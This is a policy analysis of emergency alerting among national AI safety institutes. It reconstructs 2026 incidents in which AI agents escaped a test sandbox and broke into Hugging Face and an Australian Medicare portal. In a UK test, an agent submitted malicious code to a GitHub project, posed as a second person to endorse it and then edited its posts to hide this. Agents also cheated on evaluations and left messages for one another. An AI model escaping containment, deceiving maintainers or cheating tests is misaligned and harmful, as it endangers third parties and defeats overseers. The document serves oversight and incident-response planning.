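
| Member | Money and people | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | About £100 million, dozens of researchers (2024) | By company consent, often before release; interrupted for 17 days in 2026 |
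| United States | $10 million, about a dozen staff (2024) | By company consent; the White House sought first sight of new models in 2026 |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for one programme (2024 pledge); at least 30 or so researchers (2026) | Memorandum with OpenAI (2026) |
| Japan | – | Agreement with OpenAI |
| European Union | – | Legal powers under the AI Act |

A round-the-clock desk of five people would have taken about 40 per cent of the American institute's staff in 2024 and a much smaller share of Britain's. Small institutes can still contribute a lot to joint work. Kenya, for example, wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise and the tools to go with them. But it did that work to a schedule, and emergency calls can come at any time. Smaller members would do better to have a police or cybersecurity office answer the phone and to keep their AI specialists on call.

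### What Britain and America should tell the rest

The gap in access raises the question of what the two best-informed institutes should share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that sharing with the whole Network can build agreement about AI risks, earn other governments' trust, and save the institutes from duplicating each other's work. Thurnherr also sees two main risks of sharing. Companies that depend on trade secrets might stop cooperating with an institute that shares them, and a leak might help a rival state or a criminal.

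Under the proposal, the institutes would ask whether a piece of information is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If the answer to both questions is clearly no, they should share the information by default. If either answer is yes, they should withhold it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide uncertain cases individually.

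| Information | Gain from sharing | Risk | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons from setting up an institute | Others build capacity faster | Low | Share |
| Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Common methods and fewer misunderstandings | Low | Share |
| Unfinished research, forecasts of AI risks | Less duplication, better foresight | Could point attackers or rivals in useful directions | Case by case |
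| Detailed test methods | More institutes can run the tests | Could show others how to draw out dangerous abilities | Case by case |
| Test results, after a model's release | A shared picture of current models | Companies may object to the detail | Case by case |
| Test results or model access, before release | Earlier knowledge of new risks | Leaks to competitors, lost company trust | Withhold |
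| Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Others can prepare for misuse of a stolen model | Could expose weaknesses and lead to model theft | Withhold |
| Model weights and other trade secrets | Little | Theft and misuse | Withhold |

Under the scheme, members could freely agree on a definition of an AI incident, but the British and American institutes would keep the details of any incident at a frontier company from most of the Network. Thurnherr considers the Network "in its current state" a poor forum for such reports, but allows that less detailed versions might be shareable. The scheme is explicitly provisional. If Britain or the United States gained the power to compel disclosure, for instance, its institute would have less reason to worry about staying on good terms with companies.

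### An alert with secrets in it

Thurnherr's two questions concern what happens if information gets out. They don't address what happens if it arrives too late, an omission that is reasonable for research results but not for warnings. In the Lisbon case, two countries could lose part of their water supply if no one sends a warning.

It would help to separate secrets by how long they stay dangerous. The stolen passwords are extremely sensitive until the firm changes them, after which they are worthless. The agent's escape method could be useful to attackers for months, until the developer closes the gap. An alert could therefore include short-lived secrets and leave out longer-lived ones. The Portuguese contact point needs to know which firm is at risk, which accounts the agent holds, what to do immediately and whom to call back. It doesn't need the model's test results or a description of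 the company's security.

This fits Thurnherr's allowance for less detailed reports, and institutes could arrange it in advance. An agreement between a developer and an institute could list the few facts that the institute may send abroad in an emergency without asking again. The company's lawyers would then argue about what to disclose before an emergency, not during one.

Sometimes a useful warning has to include dangerous information. Suppose the agent got in through an unknown flaw in pump-control software that utilities use in thirty countries. Defenders would need to know about the flaw, but any criminal who saw the alert could exploit it. The sender could tell utilities to disconnect the software without explaining why, but few managers would switch off a water system because a stranger told them to. The sender would probably share the details with close allies first, and other countries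 would have to act on less information.

In 2024, IAPS suggested that the Network set up its own secure channels, like those national financial intelligence units use to exchange information. It also suggested that members might best share methods for testing national-security risks only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. Both suggestions are sensible, but a secure channel only helps if the person at the other end has permission to use it. The joint exercises could not test whether members' staff had that permission, because the members worked almost entirely with public benchmarks and with models that were open or already in use.

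### From planned tests to a call at night

Personal contacts probably carry over best from the exercises to an emergency. Of the 46 people credited in the multilingual report, 33 also appear in the report on agents. For months, many of the same people in Singapore, Seoul, Nairobi, Paris and elsewhere argued over whether particular answers were harmful. If one of them called another about an agent behaving strangely, they would already know each other and understand what the other meant by a "tool call". That would help a lot with trust, as long as those people are still in their jobs and someone has their private numbers.

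The shared testing methods can also be used in an emergency, though even close partners got different scores from the same test. The members have at least learned to ask for each other's code and logs before arguing about a result, which could save hours.

The exercises are poor evidence of whether the institutes can be reached in an emergency. The participants knew the schedule, the partners and the subject in advance, and could put off a hard question until the next weekly meeting. An institute can do excellent work under those conditions and still fail to answer the phone on a Saturday morning. The members would learn more about this from an unannounced call at three in the morning, with an invented incident and a request to find the right person at a developer, than from another joint test. The call would also take very little effort.

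## Two breaches by OpenAI agents in 2026, and who was told when

Two incidents in June and July 2026 came closer to that kind of test than any joint exercise had. Agents using OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets, and into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agents internally for testing and training, and had not asked them to attack either target.

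Neither breach turned out to be an AI emergency in the sense used here, because the harm was limited, but nobody could be sure of that at the time. The companies and the Australian government have since released enough dates to show where the delays arose.

### How the Hugging Face breach unfolded

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off some of their usual safeguards and ran them in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out, guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. According to a technical report OpenAI later released, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single machine to control of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

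Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
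| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells the maker of that service about the flaw |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it, without knowing whose |
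| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI concerns agents attacking the company's research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

The date of the break-in depends on which event counts as the break-in. By 9 July the agents were already using a stranger's account on another company's service, and on 10 July they found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. They got into Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a weekend intrusion, which fits that last date, a Saturday.

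The accounts conflict more seriously over who noticed. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the attack was over and the FBI knew about it.

The technical report mostly supports the second version. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July about an attack on OpenAI itself, but the company saw no link to Hugging Face at that point. Its staff found the link the next day, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies had therefore been in contact about the break-in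 for three days, since 17 July, apparently without either realising that OpenAI's agents had caused it.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Some of its staff had seen in May that the agents were leaving each other messages, but OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the messages or why they mattered. This was an ordinary failure of communication inside one firm, and a government contact point abroad could have done very little about it.

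### Which authorities heard about Hugging Face

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement agencies by the time it published its disclosure on 16 July. It could tell them that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack from start to finish, but it didn't know which model the agent used, or whether someone had misused a commercial service or run a downloaded model.

In its account of its initial response, OpenAI names a security firm, two outside research groups and the affected companies as partners, but does not mention a government. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the incident, but does not say when. The notice probably went to the AI Office, because serious incident reports under the AI Act go to that office, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If so, OpenAI told at least one member institute directly.

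California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. There is no public record of OpenAI warning UK AISI or CAISI before it disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, though it may have done so, since it had agreements with both. UK AISI staff would have been useful to call because they had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking abilities, and OpenAI cited their results in its statement. They would have known much less about the research model that did most of the damage.

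Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), responded quickly to the public news, publishing a notice on 24 July for businesses and government bodies about what OpenAI's models had done at Hugging Face. When the notice came out, nobody in Canberra knew that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

### The Medicare breach

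Early on Friday 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about four and five in the morning, it found a way into the Medicare statistics portal. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company as saying the agent was supposed to use only published statistics, had trouble finding them, and took actions nobody had authorised.

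OpenAI learned of the Medicare case only because the July breach involving Hugging Face led it to review earlier training and test runs, eventually billions of them. Its security team had written up the case by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell Australia for another 29 days.

Information Age has used almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed. At 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". It used an address that members of the public use to report security weaknesses. Staff opened the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, during a daily check of the inbox. They started testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday.

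The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The institute is Australia's member of the Network. Australian teams had helped test agents in the Network's 2025 exercise, but the institute heard about an agent inside government systems three months after the event.

The email was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but its apology of 28 September listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. The error matters because defenders have to replace credentials that someone may have taken. A first alert will often contain mistakes like this, so the sender has to keep checking and send corrections. Like the alert itself, these should go to somebody who will read them promptly,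 rather than to an inbox that staff open once a day.

### What Australia did next

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 23 September, local time, during the UN General Assembly in New York. Government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it first. Albanese told reporters that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He ordered a forensic investigation (Open Magazine, *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate was still investigating at the time (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Albanese also complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The delay angered officials as much as the hack did (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it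 took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

OpenAI apologised five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It admitted that it should have handled its response better and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. It also described less clear-cut activity on three other Australian sites. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the data they downloaded seems to have been public. At a Victorian health agency, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI could not say how much of that material the agency had meant to make public.

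On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as explaining that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" and that it should use channels that reach several parts of a government. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

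Services Australia had no alert of its own to investigate, so an angrier or more frightened company could have kept quiet and perhaps got away with it. OpenAI eventually came forward, which considerably damaged its reputation. A government that wants companies to phone early has to show its anger at a late warning without making the next company regret giving one at all.

The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies, and is using the case to argue for an AI safety law in 2027. It has also considered making companies report cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome such a rule.

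### Why the reporting rules did not help

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" was an obstacle in the imagined Lisbon case, and lawyers who examined the real breach at Hugging Face soon afterwards found the same problem (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the definition's four branches require actual harm, and the breach had caused no injuries and only limited financial damage.

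The remaining branch covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet the first two conditions, that the model deceived its developer and that it did so outside such a test. The agents had evaded restrictions to cheat, although one could also say they had used every available means to finish a task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on set exercises and had not considered an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophic risk seemed hardest to meet.

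They object that a company would need to investigate an incident thoroughly to tell whether the law applied, even though governments want reports because they don't yet understand what has happened. This is a serious flaw for incident reports, and it makes the law unworkable for alerts. A duty officer at OpenAI on the night of 11 July could not have worked out whether the agents were "deceptive", and anyone who waited to find out would have missed the whole attack.

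The duty to report is broader in Europe but not much clearer. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that an incident without physical damage might fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as reportable. OpenAI's notice to the EU shows that the company was willing to report, or at least thought it wise, but not whether the law required it to.

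Under the EU's code of practice, companies have between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Even the two-day deadline is nearly four times as long as the agents needed to take control of several of Hugging Face's clusters. But a 15-day limit would still have helped Australia if one had applied. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email.

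GovAI recommends that legislators make seven changes to the rules, four of which would affect contact points. Companies would have to report near misses, and their reports would have to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways of identifying whose agent is responsible for an action, and trial schemes that protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. The other three changes concern what happens afterwards. They would preserve data, have serious cases investigated independently, and make sure that companies fix what went wrong and the rest of the industry learns from it. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation even when it receives a report.

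The recommendation on near misses could have made a difference on 5 July. OpenAI had just discovered that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its internal services, and it restarted such tests two days later. A regulator that had received a report of the takeover might have asked whether restarting was wise. I wouldn't claim more than that, because OpenAI's own managers had the evidence and did not yet see what it meant, but an outsider would have had less reason to want the tests running again so soon.

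Arnold and Llerena are less concerned with speed. They want rapid reporting for a small number of the most severe incidents, and think many others, including ones like Hugging Face, may allow more relaxed timelines so that the company can concentrate on repairs. That seems right for a full report, but it is much easier to judge in hindsight that the Hugging Face incident could wait. Until 20 July, nobody knew both that Hugging Face had ended the intrusion and that the attack came from a test that had gone wrong. On the evidence available on 13 July, a criminal group or a hostile state might have been running the agents and about to try another platform. Arnold and Llerena sensibly suggest letting a company send a simple notice first and the details later.

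### Hugging Face with contact points in place

If a network of contact points had existed in July, Hugging Face could have called the American one as soon as it detected the intrusion, on about Monday 13 July. The duty officer would then have learned that an AI agent of unknown origin had gained administrator-level access to a platform from which organisations around the world download models. If the attacker had tampered with those models, the damage could have spread to any of those organisations.

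Gomez and colleagues' proposal to escalate every loss of control might not have helped the officer, because nobody yet knew that a developer had lost control of anything. But the possible tampering would probably have been reason enough to alert other countries. Their contact points could have told local users to replace their access credentials and be careful with recent downloads. Hugging Face gave its users similar advice on 16 July, so the contact points would have warned them about three days earlier. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, so the earlier warning would have changed little, though it might have mattered much more in a slightly different attack.

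The contact points could have achieved more by asking questions. If the officer had called every large AI developer and asked whether it was running hacking tests that involved Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had a reason to look again at the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Hugging Face's evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server, though it is unclear when its staff found the name or recognised whose server it was. If the officer had been able to cite that name, OpenAI would have found the question very hard to dismiss.

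An answer on 14 July would have come six days before the companies worked it out themselves. OpenAI's tests were still running during those six days. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, and some of them used material left behind by the earlier attack. An earlier call might have prevented that. But OpenAI might also have answered with a confident "no", because it still did not suspect itself when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. The officer would also have to ask government testers, since UK AISI had its own incident that July.

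Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so the FBI could have made these calls without foreign help. The international list would have been essential only if the victim had been outside the United States, like the firm in Lisbon. Victims will often be abroad, as Australia found out.

Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked them because a log of an attack looks much like a request for help with one. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, ran it on their own computers, and finished in hours work that they estimated would normally take days. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. Contact points should arrange such access in advance, or keep a capable model of their own, so that their analysts don't face the same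 delay during an emergency.

### Medicare with contact points in place

In the Australian case, a staffed contact point would have helped most after OpenAI sent its email. If the email had gone to one at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, someone could have read it before 3 a.m., called OpenAI to accept its offer of a briefing, and told the AI Safety Institute and the cyber coordinator by breakfast. That would have removed nearly all of the nine-day delay.

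Australia would have needed few extra staff for this. Services Australia already had a 24-hour cybersecurity operations centre, and its analysts helped examine the weakness overnight on 14 September. They could presumably have started four days earlier if OpenAI had known how to reach them. A contact address known to companies and a rule about whom the night shift should call would have helped more here than a new institution.

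The earlier delays are harder to fix. For 54 days OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 more days it knew and kept investigating. A contact point might have shortened the second period a little. Companies are more likely to report promptly when there is an obvious person to tell and an accepted format for reporting what they haven't yet confirmed. Kwon's remarks suggest that OpenAI had neither in mind.

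The company's behaviour in July supports this. It reported the flaw in its internal service to the software's maker within a day of finding the damage, and it contacted Hugging Face the day it found the stolen credentials. Security teams have established habits for telling a vendor about a flaw or a victim about stolen passwords. They had no such habit for telling a foreign government that their own model had broken into its website, and OpenAI ended up reporting the break-in as a vulnerability. Still, Kwon said the company waited because it wanted more facts, and a phone number does not overcome that reason for delay, though a legal deadline might.

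| Case and period | Length | What caused the delay | Could a contact point have cut it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 27 June to 11 July | 14 days | OpenAI had warning signs and misjudged them | No |
| Hugging Face, about 13 to 16 July | 3 days | Hugging Face had not yet warned the public | Yes, for users in other countries |
| Hugging Face, about 13 to 20 July | 7 days | Nobody had connected the attack to OpenAI | Perhaps, by asking developers |
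| Medicare, 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not noticed | No |
| Medicare, 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew and did not report | Only if the company had used it |
| Medicare, 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning did not move through the Australian government | Yes, almost entirely |

A contact point would almost certainly have cut nine days from the 92 between the Medicare breach and the day the Prime Minister's office heard of it. Those nine days of delay occurred within one country. No published evidence shows that a foreign government knew of the danger in either case and failed to pass it on, which is the delay that a channel between governments is meant to prevent. This may be partly luck. OpenAI might easily have mentioned the Medicare portal to CAISI or UK AISI in August, and the institute would then have had information that Australia badly needed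 but no agreed way to send it.

The number of affected organisations is a better argument for an international host. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Each learned about its own case, and only OpenAI could see the whole pattern. A host that received copies of these notices could have told governments in August that research agents had been entering public databases to find statistics. Many agencies could then have checked their own portals without waiting for an email.

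The host would depend on OpenAI or a regulator for the copies. The AI Office may already hold some of the information, because the EU's code requires a company's report to identify the affected parties. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement with it. Under such an agreement, staff in Brussels who had checked a report for foreign agencies and found one could lawfully have passed the information on.

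## The UK AI Security Institute as coordinator and as source of an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, two weeks later, agents that UK AISI was testing tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and deceive the people who run it. UK AISI coordinates the Network, so it is an obvious place to keep an emergency contact list. In the seventeen months before the incident, it had also moved closer to Britain's security services, which might make it better at handling alerts but some countries less willing to send them.

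### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministerial statement the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), presented reducing these risks as a condition for economic growth from AI.

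The change brought the institute new partners. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Computer Weekly reported that the institute would also assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, which repeats the announcement's wording, also lists the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the "national security community" and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as partners. The NCSC advises the country on cybersecurity and is part of GCHQ, the agency that gathers intelligence from communications and computers.

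Bias was the main subject dropped from the institute's remit. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the government had explicitly removed it, and feared that a range of social harms would now go unaddressed. But Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change".

Kyle was mostly right about the work. AISI has since published studies of chatbots and voters, AI persuasion, and office productivity, and much more on whether people can still oversee capable models. None of the titles mentions bias, but that loss matters little for emergencies, because a biased system can do serious harm but rarely the kind that an urgent phone call would prevent.

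The ties to the security services matter more, and they have grown. The institute and the NCSC have published joint work on reporting flaws in AI safeguards and on using AI for cyber defence. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung, who had become the institute's chief technology officer in 2024, as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's directors can also address the Prime Minister directly, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

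The institute is still a research organisation inside the science ministry. There is no public information on how much intelligence it receives or whether its staff may pass any of it abroad.

### Staff, money and models

Current figures for the institute's staff and budget are hard to find. It had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and has grown since. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, so it could probably afford a night desk. Technical staff are scarcer than money, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who call them the institute's most critical asset, warn against overstretching them.

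AISI reported that those staff had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. The staff still depend on the developers' goodwill. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. AISI stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

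For one important model, the gap lasted longer than the 17-day interruption that followed Washington's request in September. Anthropic had already left the institute out when it released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported this on 9 September, more than a month before the US government changed its mind. Anthropic gave no reason at the time and did not connect the decision with the institute's July findings about an earlier version, Mythos 5. The institute was not cut off entirely, since it published a study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. But for several weeks, the Network's coordinator would have had to judge an emergency involving Mythos 5.1 without having tested the model.

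### What the agents did in July

The July test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into to find a hidden piece of data. UK AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one, and tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had also given the agents open internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would.

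In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The institute found none in the 44 runs of the other five models. These counts do not reliably measure how often each model misbehaves, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

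That agent had chosen a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and proposed a malicious change to it. The technical report, as Willison (2026) quotes it, describes a second account that posed as another person and endorsed the change. The agent also wrote to the project's maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and someone else warned publicly that it was malware. The agent then edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

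Agents in separate runs also helped each other, much as OpenAI's agents had done on their message board. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also used a login credential that another company's agent had left in the open.

The institute has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert. If the reviewer had accepted the code, it could have reached the project's users in any country.

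The set-up partly explains the agents' behaviour. Faulty instructions in some runs led them to think that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told them what they must not do on the internet. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgement.

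It had reason to do so that week. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed its role in the Hugging Face breach, and UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. The test began on 25 July with the internet connection open. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising". The institute's staff may have thought the Hugging Face case did not apply to them, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment and theirs were allowed online. A useful alert would therefore have had to report the news and also tell other testers what to do, such as cut internet access until they had reviewed their tests.

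### How fast the news travelled

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 25 July | The test begins; the unsanctioned behaviour dates from this day |
| Tuesday 28 July, morning | Security monitoring flags unusual data leaving a test system; within about an hour, staff stop the runs and isolate the machines |
| 28 July, later | UK AISI briefs the NCSC and other authorities |
| 3 August | UK AISI tells OpenAI |
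| By 4 August | UK AISI has told GitHub |
| 4 August | UK AISI publishes its account |
| 1 October | UK AISI announces that it can resume most testing |

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that institute staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alarm and disabled access to the tested models for every user later that day. By then, the agents had been active for up to three days. The alarm came from general security monitoring, which detected traffic passing through an anonymity network. No system monitored the agents themselves as they worked, so an agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after the fact would not be enough.

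The quick containment is also weaker evidence of readiness than it seems, because the alarm went off on a Tuesday morning. The institute might have contained the incident just as quickly on the Saturday night, but that was not tested.

At least one outsider recognised the malicious code while the agent was still running, but could not have known that a British government computer was behind the account. The natural step was to complain to GitHub, which could have closed the account without learning whose agent it was. A duty officer who heard about the case could have asked developers and government testers to check their systems, as in the Hugging Face example. Better ways to trace agents would help more, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI itself research how to identify agents and trace what they do.

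Others in the British government learned of the incident on the first day, but OpenAI did not learn of it until six days after the alarm, one day before publication. Five days earlier, on 29 July, Irregular, a private firm that tests models for OpenAI, had reported a separate incident to the company, in which a badly configured test let models break into a real website. OpenAI responded to both incidents by promising clearer procedures for notification and escalation with its testers, and talks that would include national AI institutes. Anthropic's model was responsible for most of the actions in the British incident, but the date on which Anthropic learned of it is not public.

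The delay probably caused no damage, since UK AISI had stopped its own runs. But developers supply the same model to several testers, so a developer that knew on 28 July could have asked the other testers that week to check their internet connections and search their logs.

There is no public record of UK AISI telling any other Network member about the incident before 4 August. Its incident report mentions GitHub, other affected parties, the two developers and an outside reviewer, but no foreign institute. AISI may well have called a few colleagues privately, or the NCSC may have told its counterparts abroad. AISI knew whom to call, because the Network's members had just met in Seoul, and it published its account of the meeting two days before the test began. In May it had also signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings.

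Most members probably had no access to Mythos 5 with its filters off, so few could have been running an identical test. A short message on the evening of 28 July would still have been worthwhile, saying that agents with open internet access had attacked real people during one of the Institute's tests and asking members to check their own. It would have contained no company secrets and needed no treaty. If the coordinator did not send it, the most likely reason is that members had never agreed to send each other such warnings.

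No outside reporting rule clearly filled this gap. The California and EU duties discussed earlier apply to companies that develop models, and UK AISI is a government tester. Gomez and colleagues would escalate any loss of control by a developer, but here the developer was not running the agent. The agent also had not escaped, which CyberScoop noted as a difference from the earlier cases in *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. An officer who applied such rules literally at night might have set the case aside. The rules should cover anyone who operates a capable model, including a government.

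The institute's later research is also relevant to triage. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour. If a log shows that an agent believed it was in an exercise, the analyst should not treat the alert as less urgent.

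### What a turn to security does to an alerting role

The turn gives the institute partners who are used to emergencies. UK AISI could brief the NCSC within hours because the two already worked together. The NCSC also runs Early Warning, a free service that notifies organisations of threats to their networks, so an alert about the Lisbon firm would have an established route to any British company with the same problem. The link to the Home Office brings UK AISI closer to crisis officials than most of the early institutes were. Staff who work with defence and intelligence colleagues presumably need security clearances, so an ally could send them secret material that it would not put in an ordinary email.

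Security agencies also keep people on call, rehearse for emergencies and act on incomplete information, which researchers often aren't used to doing. After the July incident, several of the institute's teams rebuilt its testing controls with NCSC support. The institute lists the completed changes as tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a redesign of the tests. Some of that experience would carry over to an emergency desk.

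The drawbacks appear mainly abroad. Kyle promised in 2025 to protect British citizens "and those of our allies", which is natural for a security minister but leaves out much of the world. In the Lisbon case, Portugal is an ally and Brazil is not, though the same agent threatens both countries' pumps. British officials would probably want to warn Brazil too, but they might first have to remove anything that came from an ally's intelligence and ask that ally for permission, which takes time.

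A government outside the alliance would also think carefully before sending an alert to London. To ask for help, it might have to describe a weakness in its own water system to an institute that works closely with part of GCHQ, an agency that also breaks into foreign computers. The British could promise not to exploit the information, but the other government could not check that they had kept the promise. This would make it much harder for the institute to meet the requirement of trust, even if nobody in London ever misused an alert. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* presents the partnership with the defence laboratory as part of a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and foreign officials could easily see it the same way.

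The security label has not guaranteed allies' trust either. The White House treated new models as national assets when it had them withheld from Britain, a close intelligence partner. Other governments that see AI mainly as a national security matter could apply the same reasoning to incidents and withhold details from other countries until their own systems are safe.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, by contrast, see UK AISI as a possible "honest broker" in technical matters, since it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. Its recent record gives them some support. In 2026 it signed a joint statement with Germany, which has no seat of its own in the Network. It also published an unflattering account of its own mistakes within a week of finding them, which few security agencies would have done. The institute has evidently remained open about some of its work under its new name. However, British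 ministers see the coordinator's role partly as national leadership. DIGIT quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as promising that Britain would "lead from the front".

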